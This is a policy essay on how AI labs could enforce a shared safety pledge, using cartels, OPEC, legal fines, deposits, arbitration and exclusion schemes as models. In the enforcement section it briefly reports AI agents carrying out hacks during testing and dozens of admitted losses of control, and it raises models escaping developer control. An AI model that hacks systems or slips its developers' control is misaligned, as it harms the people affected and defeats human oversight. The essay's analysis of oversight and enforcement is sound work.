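The United Arab Emirates left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, after 59 years in OPEC. It had spent heavily on new capacity and had long complained that its quota left too much of that capacity idle. By September its output was 15% higher than in February, even though the US-Israeli war with Iran had disrupted Gulf shipping. The US Energy Information Administration expects the departure to cut OPEC's share of world crude production from 35% to 31%, according to Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

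Angola left OPEC in January 2024 after a dispute over a quota based on outside estimates, and Iraq may follow after a similar dispute. OPEC+ had hired an American consultancy, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, to estimate how much each member could produce, and planned to base the 2027 quotas on its findings. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq rejected the consultancy's figure of 4.9 million barrels a day as too low and held up the review at the meeting of 29 November. The group announced no quotas for 2027 and may not settle them until June. *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (Al-Monitor, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its membership. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) notes that Iraq's oil ministry denies this.

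The ministers had approved the capacity review's method a year before they saw its results, but Iraq still contested them. A pledge that limits research to a share of each lab's computing power will need a figure for that lab's total, and some lab will think its figure is unfair. Signatories should agree before the count that the auditor's figure will apply until a panel changes it. Otherwise, one lab can suspend the limit for everyone by disputing its figure.

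### What price-fixing cartels did about cheats

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains why a cartel may fight price wars even if nobody cheats. In its model, each firm can see the market price but not how much the others sell, so it can't tell whether a low price means that somebody has sold more than agreed or only that demand has fallen. The firms settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

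The threat of retaliation is enough to stop every firm from cheating. But sometimes the price falls because demand has fallen, and the firms must still retaliate, even though each can work out that nobody cheated, because letting a low price pass would make cheating safe.

Labs would face the same difficulty if they judged each other by released models. A sudden jump in a rival's results may mean that the rival broke the waiting period or that it had a good idea. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that the labs mistake a good idea for a violation, and that they abandon the pledge for a year each time. They would keep the pledge for ten quarters on average and then abandon it for four, spending 29% of the time without it even if no lab ever cheated. If better information reduced the chance of a mistake to 2%, that share would fall to 7%.

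The Sugar Institute, which included nearly all US cane sugar refiners between 1927 and 1936, got this better information by having its members talk to each other. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses notes from its weekly meetings. The Institute required refiners to announce prices openly, banned secret discounts and standardised the terms of sale, so that hidden price cuts were easier to spot. It did not fix prices or output directly. When a refiner was suspected of cheating, the others raised it at a meeting and heard its explanation, which was sometimes innocent. Refiners did cheat, contrary to Green and Porter's model, but the others usually responded late and on a small scale, often by matching the particular concession, rather than starting a general price war over each violation.

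The producers of lysine, an additive in animal feed, made over-sellers compensate the others. In 1992 the American company Archer Daniels Midland and its Asian rivals agreed on prices without settling how much each would sell, and the agreement broke down in 1993. They then added sales quotas and a way of enforcing them:

1. Each company received a sales volume for the year.
2. It reported its sales to the group every month.
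3. At the end of the year, a company that had sold too much had to buy the excess from companies that had sold too little.

The producers of citric acid, again including Archer Daniels Midland, had a similar arrangement. Suppose a tonne costs $600 to make and sells for $1,000. A company that sells 1,000 tonnes too many gains $400,000. If it must then buy 1,000 tonnes from a rival at $1,000 each instead of making them, it loses $400,000, and the rival recovers the profit it missed. The purchase cancels the gain, but only if the company reports its sales truthfully or someone catches it lying. These arrangements were crimes, and an Archer Daniels Midland executive was recording the lysine meetings for the FBI. In 1996 the company paid a $100 million fine for both cartels.

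*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of earlier research, concludes that cheating breaks up cartels only occasionally. New competitors and disputes about how to adapt the agreement to changed conditions are bigger threats. The troubles of OPEC+ in 2026 fit this pattern, since the Emirates and Iraq objected to their shares after conditions had changed.

Their later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), compares the two methods more directly. Cartels with a compensation scheme were significantly less likely to collapse, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may be a symptom of collapse as much as a cause, because a cartel that is already failing has more cheats to punish. The sample contains only cartels that the authorities caught. Still, the finding is consistent with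 what the Sugar Institute did, and it supports trying compensation first.

### If labs retaliate by dropping safeguards

A price war in oil hurts producers but helps anyone who buys petrol. If labs retaliate against a broken safety pledge by breaking it too, they put the public at greater risk. Suppose one lab releases a model without the promised tests for misuse in biological weapons, and two others respond by skipping the same tests. Three untested models are then on the market, and most of the people at risk have no connection with any of the labs.

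Some labs have already written conditions of this kind into their own safety frameworks. Before making an adjustment under its April 2025 clause on rivals' unsafe releases, described earlier, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

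Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, the policy had a similar clause. The company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

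The companies justify these clauses by arguing that one lab's restraint achieves little if another lab creates the same danger anyway. That is sometimes true. If a rival has already released a model that gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, withholding the same help protects few people. The argument is much weaker for other safeguards. A second lab that leaves its model weights unprotected gives thieves a second target, and a second model that might escape its developer's control adds another danger.

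The clauses have some deterrent value, because a lab that expects its rivals to respond in kind cannot expect to keep its lead. But they work badly against the labs that matter most. A leader has little to fear from a follower that relaxes its safeguards and still trails by six months. Rivals also know that a lab that takes the danger seriously will hesitate to carry out the threat.

The clauses also leave each lab to decide whether its rival's safeguards are comparable. Lab A may misjudge Lab B and relax its own safeguards, giving Lab C grounds to do the same. Oil exporters eventually end a price war because they are losing money, but labs that have all dropped a costly safeguard may be saving money, so they have less reason to restore it.

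A shared pledge could replace these separate clauses with a common one on stricter terms:

- A lab may relax a duty only after the independent panel has found that a rival breached that same duty.
- It may relax the duty only as far as the rival did. If the rival used a model 40 days early, the others may shorten one waiting period by up to 40 days.
- The permission expires on a fixed date.
- It never covers the protection of model weights or safeguards against biological and chemical weapons.

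Hearing the accused lab first and then responding in kind follows the Sugar Institute's practice. Such a response still makes the public less safe for a while. Its main use is to assure honest labs that a cheating lab will not leave them far behind, and a pledge with other adequate penalties may not need it.

### Why repaying the time is not enough

Repayment does not require anyone to drop a safeguard. A lab that used a new model 40 days early would owe 40 days, which it could make up by waiting 100 days instead of 60 before using its next model. Unlike the punitive delays in the previous section, repayment makes the lab give back only the time it took.

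If a lab must repay only one day for each day it gained, it can expect to come out ahead whenever detection is uncertain. A lab that gains 40 days and has a 50% chance of being caught expects to repay 20. If there is also a 20% chance that the debt will no longer matter when it falls due, the expected repayment drops to 16 days and the lab comes out 24 days ahead. That 20% chance would leave it 8 days ahead even if detection were certain. With both probabilities included, removing the expected gain would require a penalty of 2.5 days for each day gained, as calculated earlier.

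A debt measured in chip-days also becomes easier to repay as a lab grows. Suppose a lab with 1 million chips exceeds its research limit by 60,000 chips for 90 days and promises to repay the 5.4 million chip-days a year later. If it has 2 million chips by then, repaying the debt over 90 days would take 3% of its computing power, whereas the original excess was 6%. Iraq benefited in a similar way when its quota rose. Setting the debt as a share of computing power would avoid this problem.

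Repayment is more useful for small, honest mistakes that nobody wants to take to a hearing. Suppose labs publish accounts of how they use their computing power every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose. A lab that reported using 17% for capabilities research, against a limit of 15%, could drop to 13% for the next two weeks, with no finding of fault. The panel would step in only if the lab missed the repayment, kept going over the limit, or had hidden the excess. Prompt repayment would also prevent a debt like Kazakhstan's from building up. For larger debts, the panel should write the schedule, require equal instalments from the first month, and treat a missed instalment as a new breach.

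The lysine companies' version, in which a company that sold more than its share bought from one that sold less, is harder to copy. If the offender had to give computing power to its rivals, they could do more capabilities research, which a pledge meant to slow progress should not encourage. The offender could instead give the 5.4 million chip-days to outside safety evaluators. It would still lose the computing power immediately, and no rival would gain from accusing it.

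### What either method needs

Retaliation and repayment both require prompt figures on what each member is doing. OPEC publishes its estimates about two weeks after the end of each month, and even then half a million barrels can remain in dispute. The labs have no comparable system, and METR took eleven weeks to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Because a head start can compound, a lab that waits a long time and then repays only the days it originally gained may not restore its rivals' position.

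Retaliation also needs a member that can absorb losses. Saudi Arabia could fight a price war because it had spare capacity, large financial reserves and some of the lowest oil production costs in the world. Among the labs, Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on investors and might not survive a long contest. But a lab's ability to absorb its own losses is less reassuring when most of the losses fall on other people.

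Finally, the members must expect to deal with each other for a long time. Oil exporters have reserves that will last decades, so a country that cheats this year still needs its partners' restraint next year. Even so, the Emirates decided they would do better alone. Among labs, the threat of retaliation weakens near the end of a race, as the repeated-game condition showed. A repayment due next year is no more secure unless the other signatories already hold something valuable that belongs to the lab, because the lab can leave before paying.

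## Fines, deposits and forfeits

Financial penalties take three forms. A legislature can set a fine, labs can agree by contract that an offender will owe a certain sum, or each lab can pay a deposit in advance and forfeit some of it after a breach. Deposits are harder to evade than fines or contractual debts because somebody else already holds the money.

| | Fine set by law | Sum agreed by contract | Deposit |
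|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | A public authority or a court | An arbitrator or court, when another party to the contract brings a claim | A panel, which instructs whoever holds the money |
| Who receives it | Usually the treasury or a public fund | Whoever the contract names | Whoever the contract names |
| When the lab pays | After the case and any appeals | After the ruling, if it can and will | Before any breach |
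| Whether the lab must consent | No | Yes | Yes |

### The fines now in law

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that allow fines against frontier developers. Legislators did not write these laws to enforce a shared pledge, but a lab that breaks a pledge may also break one of the laws.

| Law | Start | Maximum fine | Does breaking one's own published framework count? |
|---|---|---|---|
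| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Yes, from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Commission can fine since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not in itself |

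*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) fines developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue for four failures: not publishing or filing a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, not reporting a critical safety incident, and not following their own safety framework. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) penalizes the same four. Illinois added a fifth, failing to have the yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

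These fines are tiny for a large lab, because one with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. California's bill once had a higher maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 leaves open whether a lab that ignores its framework for 40 days has committed one violation or forty, but even forty maximum fines would take back only 2% of a $2 billion gain.

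Still, labs could easily use the rule on frameworks to give a pledge some legal force. If each signatory copied the pledge into its published framework, breaking it could become a violation of state law. But a framework under these laws deals with catastrophic risk, which California defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The labs would have to present a waiting period as protection against such an incident. A lab may also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the pledge would still need the notice period suggested earlier.

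Only the EU's fine is large enough to matter to a frontier lab, and even 3% of turnover would be less than the lab gained by breaking the waiting period in the earlier example. The Commission can impose the fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, for withholding information, or for refusing access for an evaluation. A company that ignores its own framework does not automatically break the Act. But companies that follow the EU's code of practice use their frameworks to show that they manage serious risks, so ignoring one would be evidence against them.

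### What enforcement has produced so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a lab under any of these four laws. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect.

The EU may be the first to act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December or January over the summer's hacks by their AI agents. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models were in testing at the time of the hacks. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. However, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far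 the Act reaches.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most categories of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has reported that the hack hurt anyone. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has admitted would come to at most about $200,000. Counting every misleading statement that reached a customer could raise the total to hundreds of millions of dollars.

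OpenAI replied that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts and heavily redacted messages. If so, a state with legal power to demand evidence has learned less than an embedded evaluator might.

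Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups have also sued five AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than money.

The sponsors of the three state laws do not seem to think the laws are enough. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to negotiate a common framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. It did not propose a penalty for breaking the framework.

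### Why a court may refuse to enforce an agreed sum

Labs that want larger or faster penalties can write them into a contract, but courts in the United States and other common-law countries treat a breach of contract as something to compensate, not punish. The parties can agree on the compensation in advance (called liquidated damages), but a court can refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

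American courts generally ask whether the sum set in the contract was a reasonable estimate of the loss, taking into account how hard the loss would be to prove. California presumes that a sum agreed between businesses is valid, so the party that broke the contract must show that the sum was unreasonable when the businesses signed.

A penalty large enough to deter a lab may be more than a court would accept as compensation. The $4 billion penalty in the earlier example was twice the lab's gain. If the lab's rivals lost as much as it gained, a court might accept the first $2 billion as compensation. The other $2 billion was added only because the lab might not have been caught, and the lab's lawyers would argue that it isn't compensation.

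English law is more permissive. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that an agreed sum is unenforceable only if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract kept. In the same judgment, it upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing. Labs that chose English law could argue that they have a legitimate interest in keeping the whole pledge credible, and that this interest is worth more than the loss from one breach.

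The drafting matters under either system. Courts are suspicious of a clause that charges the same sum for trivial and serious breaches, so a charge for each day gained is safer than a flat $4 billion. The signatories should also record how they chose the figure.

A lawyer might avoid the rule against penalties by calling the sum a fee. The contract would allow a lab to start using its model early for a daily price in the millions of dollars. If a court accepted that description, the rule would not apply, because a lab that paid would not have broken the contract. But the pledge would then no longer forbid early use, and rich labs could pay to start early.

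### What deposits and arbitration change

With a deposit, a bank or trustee already holds the money. After a ruling, the bank or trustee pays it out, and a lab that objects has to sue to get it back. If the contract keeps the deposit in place for, say, a year after a lab leaves the pledge, the lab cannot take the money with it.

A penalty can be smaller if the lab pays a deposit, because the deposit removes most of the risk that the penalty will no longer hurt the lab. That risk added $1 billion to the fine in the earlier example.

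Calling a payment a deposit does not exempt it from the rule against penalties. In a 1993 Jamaican case, a bank selling land kept a 25% deposit when the buyer failed to pay on time. The Privy Council in London ordered the bank to return the deposit, less any damages the bank could prove, because the customary deposit was 10% and the bank could not justify asking for more.

Arbitration helps more with that problem. Arbitrators may apply the same rule, but if they uphold the sum, courts will rarely reconsider whether they were right. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, also requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions, so a lab that had moved its money abroad would still have to pay.

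Deposits are expensive to keep. If a lab pays investors 12% a year for capital and the deposit earns 4%, leaving $4 billion with a trustee costs it $320 million a year, even if it never breaks the pledge. A bank guarantee would usually cost less, though the bank would want collateral. The labs could also deposit their own shares. If a breach put a lab on course to win the race, its shares would rise and the forfeit would grow with the gain, so nobody would need to estimate the gain. But the shares would be worth least when a lab was desperate, which may be when it is most likely to cheat.

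An independent fund for safety research would be a better recipient of forfeited money than rivals, who would then have a reason to make accusations, or the panel, which would have a reason to believe them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes close to paying the panel. In the version that one chamber sent on for final passage, fines go to a fund connected with the attorney general, who brings the cases. Money paid to a research fund would look less like compensation, though, because the fund did not suffer the loss. That is another reason to prefer arbitration.

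### The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety

The best-known example of rivals binding themselves in this way comes from the clothing industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (here, the Bangladesh Accord). More than 200 brands eventually joined. They agreed to have their suppliers independently inspected, to make them fix hazards by set deadlines, and to offer them terms of business that made the repairs affordable.

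The contract dealt with disputes in three steps:

1. A party took its complaint to a steering committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide.
2. Either side could take the decision to binding arbitration.
3. The winner could ask a court in the other party's home country to enforce the award under the New York Convention.

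In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers complete repairs on time and had not helped to make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled before a hearing on the merits, one in December 2017 for an undisclosed amount and the other in January 2018 for $2.3 million. Of the $2.3 million, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 was for a fund the unions ran to support workers. The brands' names remain confidential.

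The Bangladesh Accord had no schedule of penalties. The amount that became public seems to reflect the cost of repairs. At about $13,000 per factory, it was small for a multinational, and the unions took more than a year to get it. A pledge between labs would need a fixed sum and much shorter deadlines.

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies, many of which objected to the legal liability in the Bangladesh Accord, founded a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, in July 2013. Like the Accord, it inspected factories and set repair plans, and it could pursue members for unpaid contributions. But unions were not parties to it, so they could not take a brand to arbitration over unsafe factories.

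The results do not clearly favour the binding agreement, the Bangladesh Accord. By late 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs, and the Accord reported about 90%. Labour groups had accused the Alliance of describing factories as on track when they were behind schedule. Several hundred factories also supplied members of both schemes, so some of the Alliance's success may have been due to the Accord. Both schemes also cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs, which was probably a more immediate threat to a factory owner than a lawsuit in The Hague.

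The arbitration clause let someone other than a competitor bring a claim. The brands might never have sued each other, since any of them could have been sued next. Labs have the same reason to overlook each other's lapses. They could make an independent trustee a party to the contract, with the right to see the auditor's findings and a duty to act on them.

### Whether fines deter large firms

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) is the usual warning about fines. Six of the ten Israeli day-care centres it studied began fining parents about $3 for collecting their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

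Some large firms have responded to fines much as the parents did. American fuel-economy rules long charged carmakers a fixed amount per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which their fleets missed the standard. For decades, several European luxury carmakers routinely paid, while General Motors, Ford and Toyota complied, though all faced the same rate. The companies that paid treated the fine as a cost of selling powerful cars. American manufacturers seem to have regarded a violation as breaking the law and worried about how shareholders and the public would react.

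Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 came to about 9% of the company's revenue for the previous year, three times the share that the AI Act allows. People often cite it as a fine too small to hurt, because Facebook's shares rose when the news broke. The rise is weak evidence, since Facebook had already warned investors to expect a fine of up to $5 billion and the share price had probably fallen earlier.

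There is also evidence that fines work. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found in 2005 that one additional fine in a state cut violations there by about two-thirds the following year. Most of the effect was on mills that had not been fined but had learned that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other measures without a fine had no detectable effect. But in 2014 Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime and found little consistent effect from punishment alone, and better results where regulators combined several measures.

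The mills could expect regular inspections and many more years under the same regulator, while labs may have neither. Offenders are most likely to treat a fine as a price when they know the amount, the conduct is profitable and they face no other penalty. That is why Red Bull's $7 million fine mattered less than the testing time the team lost. A panel should be able to order a lab to stop the conduct as well as pay for it, and should raise the fine sharply if the lab repeats it.

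### What a money penalty needs

Money is useful only if four conditions hold, and labs' current pledges meet few of them.

An arbitrator can make a lab pay only if the lab has broken a legal obligation. The White House Accord creates no legal obligations, so no arbitrator could make a signatory pay for having no auditor on 1 January. The signatories would need a separate contract that makes the deadlines legally binding.

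A lab must also be able to pay. American coal companies have to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but some states let large companies back this guarantee with only their own promise to pay. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, Wyoming held $411 million of these promises from the company and settled for a priority claim to $61 million while the case went on. A panel could end up in the same position if a lab spends all its investors' money, or if a rich lab signs through a subsidiary with no assets. To prevent the second problem, the parent company should sign.

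To set a fine or deposit, the signatories need a rough idea of what the lab gains from a breach. In the earlier illustration based on Gan's model, a two-month lead was worth anything from $2 billion to $34 billion. A $4 billion deposit would exceed the gain at the low end but fall far short of it at the high end. Delays are therefore a better penalty for breaches that could decide the race. Financial penalties work better for breaches of duties that cost a known amount to perform. If a lab saves $20 million by not hiring an auditor, and everybody can see that it has not hired one, a charge of $25 million is enough, with more for each further month.

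Someone outside the lab's control must collect the penalty. In 2014 NPR and the newsletter *Mine Safety and Health News* found that American mine operators owed nearly $70 million in overdue safety fines. Mines with overdue fines had injury rates about 50% higher than mines whose operators paid. The regulator had inspected the mines, proved the violations and set the fines, but it could not shut a mine when its operator refused to pay.

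## Exclusion from membership, supplies and markets

Unlike the mine regulator, the body that regulates American stockbrokers can expel a firm for not paying a fine, and an expelled firm has to stop trading for the public.

The harm from an exclusion depends on the offender's best substitute. Suppose a lab pays a cloud company $10 billion a year for computing power. If the lab is cut off and another company will supply the same for $11 billion, it pays an extra $1 billion a year and has the trouble of moving. If no other company has the chips, the lab loses everything it would have done with them.

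### How FINRA expels a securities firm

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join such an association, and FINRA is the only one. It had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*.

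FINRA seldom expels a firm. Its *Key Statistics* lists 19 expulsions between 2020 and 2024, compared with 1,102 bars on individuals. Bars on individuals prevent the owner of an expelled firm from opening another. Labs could not easily copy these bars, because an agreement among competitors not to hire someone is itself legally risky.

A firm that has not paid its dues, or has disobeyed an earlier order, faces a fast-track procedure, which a notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes:

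1. FINRA sends the firm a notice of what it must do to keep its membership.
2. The firm complies or asks for a hearing, which puts the cancellation on hold. If it does neither, its membership ends 7 to 21 days after the notice.
3. A hearing officer or panel decides, and can expel the firm.
4. The firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, to review the decision. After that it can go to court.

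Until 2025, an expulsion could take effect before the SEC had reviewed it. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, argued that a private body should not be able to close a business without government review. In November 2024, an appeals court in Washington ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 June 2025, and the same day FINRA filed a rule change that extended the wait to other expulsions. More limits may follow. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that a court ruled in June against an owner who had never registered with FINRA, but also questioned disciplinary trials without juries.

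These limits come with government backing. Courts scrutinise FINRA closely because a firm cannot lawfully stay in business without it. A pledge that labs joined by contract would raise fewer constitutional objections, but a lab could leave it and continue operating without difficulty.

A supplier can also exclude a firm. Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban* reports that the largest US clearing agency, which completes trades between brokers, decided to stop serving a brokerage that has since closed. The SEC upheld that decision but cancelled the brokerage's fine.

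### How browsers drop a certificate issuer

When somebody visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate of the site's identity. If the browser does not trust the company that issued it, it shows a full-page warning. Certificates from an issuer that the main browsers distrust are therefore almost useless to ordinary websites. Each browser maker decides for itself which issuers to trust, without a vote or a court ruling.

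In March 2017 Google proposed to withdraw trust from Symantec, one of the largest issuers of website certificates. Google had concluded that Symantec failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty. After months of public argument, Google settled on a timetable that required new Symantec certificates to come from another issuer's systems from December 2017. In April 2018 Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Google had begun requiring Symantec to record all its certificates in public logs. That October, 19 months after the first proposal, Chrome stopped trusting the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert.

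The warnings would have appeared on the websites of Symantec's customers, who had done nothing wrong. Most customers replaced their certificates in time, but in October 2018 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that more than 1% of the million most popular sites had not, and postponed its own last step.

Google avoided disrupting customers when it acted against Entrust, a smaller issuer with a long record of faulty certificates and slow corrections. In June 2024 it announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 31 October, a date it later moved to 11 November. Certificates issued earlier kept working until they expired, so no website had to change anything immediately. Entrust lost its future sales, and early in 2025 it too sold its certificate business.

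Browser makers can also act within days. In 2011, hackers obtained false certificates from the Dutch issuer DigiNotar, and someone used one to spy on Iranian users of Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates almost at once, and the company was bankrupt within a month.

This was possible because certificates from different issuers are nearly interchangeable, so customers can switch in an afternoon, and because the public logs let anyone check what an issuer has done. A hospital that has built its software around one lab's model would take longer to switch, and labs have no public logs yet.

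### The diamond bourses

Diamond dealers have used exclusion without a government mandate or control of a technical gateway. Lisa Bernstein described their system in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), a study centred on New York's Diamond Dealers Club, which had about 2,000 members. Dealers there trade valuable stones on a handshake. Each member agrees on joining to take disputes to the club's arbitrators rather than to court.

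About 150 disputes a year reached the club, and most were settled by conciliation before an arbitrator ruled. If a dealer lost and did not pay within about ten days, the club posted the dealer's name where other members would see it. Bourses in other countries posted it too, and a dealer expelled from one bourse, such as New York's, could not trade in the others, such as Antwerp's.

The bourses also relied on social ties that the labs do not have. Many dealers belonged to the same Orthodox Jewish communities, and a cheat could lose friends and their family's reputation as well as access to the trading floor. Bernstein noted that these ties were loosening as the trade grew. Labs could copy the mutual recognition of exclusions, though, since one supplier's exclusion works only if the other suppliers honour it.

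### What happened when a club had no real threat

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. Members reported on their own progress. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but for many years it expelled nobody for that reason. An expelled company could also have gone on making and selling chemicals.

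Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. The companies that joined already tended to be dirtier than the rest. King and Lenox found no sign that joining made them improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

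Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used statistical methods meant to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that did not. Plants whose owners took part polluted 15.9% more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of that decline. Membership may have reduced some of the pressure to improve by reassuring regulators and neighbours.

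In a companion study, the same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, which Responsible Care made about 69% less likely. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. By the same logic, labs may need little enforcement to keep a pledge to prevent embarrassing failures of their own products, but much more to keep a pledge about risks that fall mainly on the public.

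In 2002 the association began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, at first by the end of 2007 and then every three years. A missing certificate is far easier to prove than a weak effort, so the association finally had a clear ground for removing a member. But auditors certify the management system and do not set a limit on emissions. The data in both pollution studies also end before the requirement took effect, so they show that the programme failed without certification but not whether certification fixed it.

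### What others could withhold from a lab

Labs depend on other organisations for several things, and the organisations differ in how hard and how fast they could strike.

| What the lab would lose | Who controls it | Harm to the lab | Speed | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the Frontier Model Forum and its threat information | The member companies | Small in money; weaker defences | Days or weeks | The lab's users, and labs that no longer receive its warnings |
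| Cloud computing | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and smaller companies | Severe, unless the lab owns its data centres | Hours in principle, longer if the contract requires notice | Everyone who relies on the lab's models |
| New chips | Mainly Nvidia, with Google and Amazon for their own designs | Slight at first, severe within a year or two | Months | Data-centre builders and the supplier |
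| Government contracts | Governments | Moderate, or worse if other customers take fright | Days to order, months to complete | Agencies and their contractors |
| App stores | Apple and Google | Moderate for a consumer business, slight for one that sells to companies | Hours | Consumers |
| Insurance | Commercial insurers | Slight while the lab can pay its own claims | Usually at the yearly renewal | Accident victims, if the lab cannot pay |

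Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This information is useful, but no lab needs it to train a model or win a customer. In this respect, the Forum resembles Responsible Care more than FINRA.

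**Computing power** is the closest thing labs have to a gateway. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Nvidia has signed the Accord, but the text does not require it to withhold chips from a lab that breaks the agreement.

A halt in chip deliveries works slowly because the lab keeps the chips it has. If a lab doubles its computing power every year, a 90-day halt would leave it with about 16% less than it had planned, and a six-month halt with about 29% less. If deliveries then resumed at the old pace, the lab would stay 90 days or six months behind schedule. During the halt, it could move chips from serving customers to research, so a halt needs the same limit on research computing as a delayed release does. A halt by Nvidia would affect Google, which designs its own chips, much less than it would affect OpenAI.

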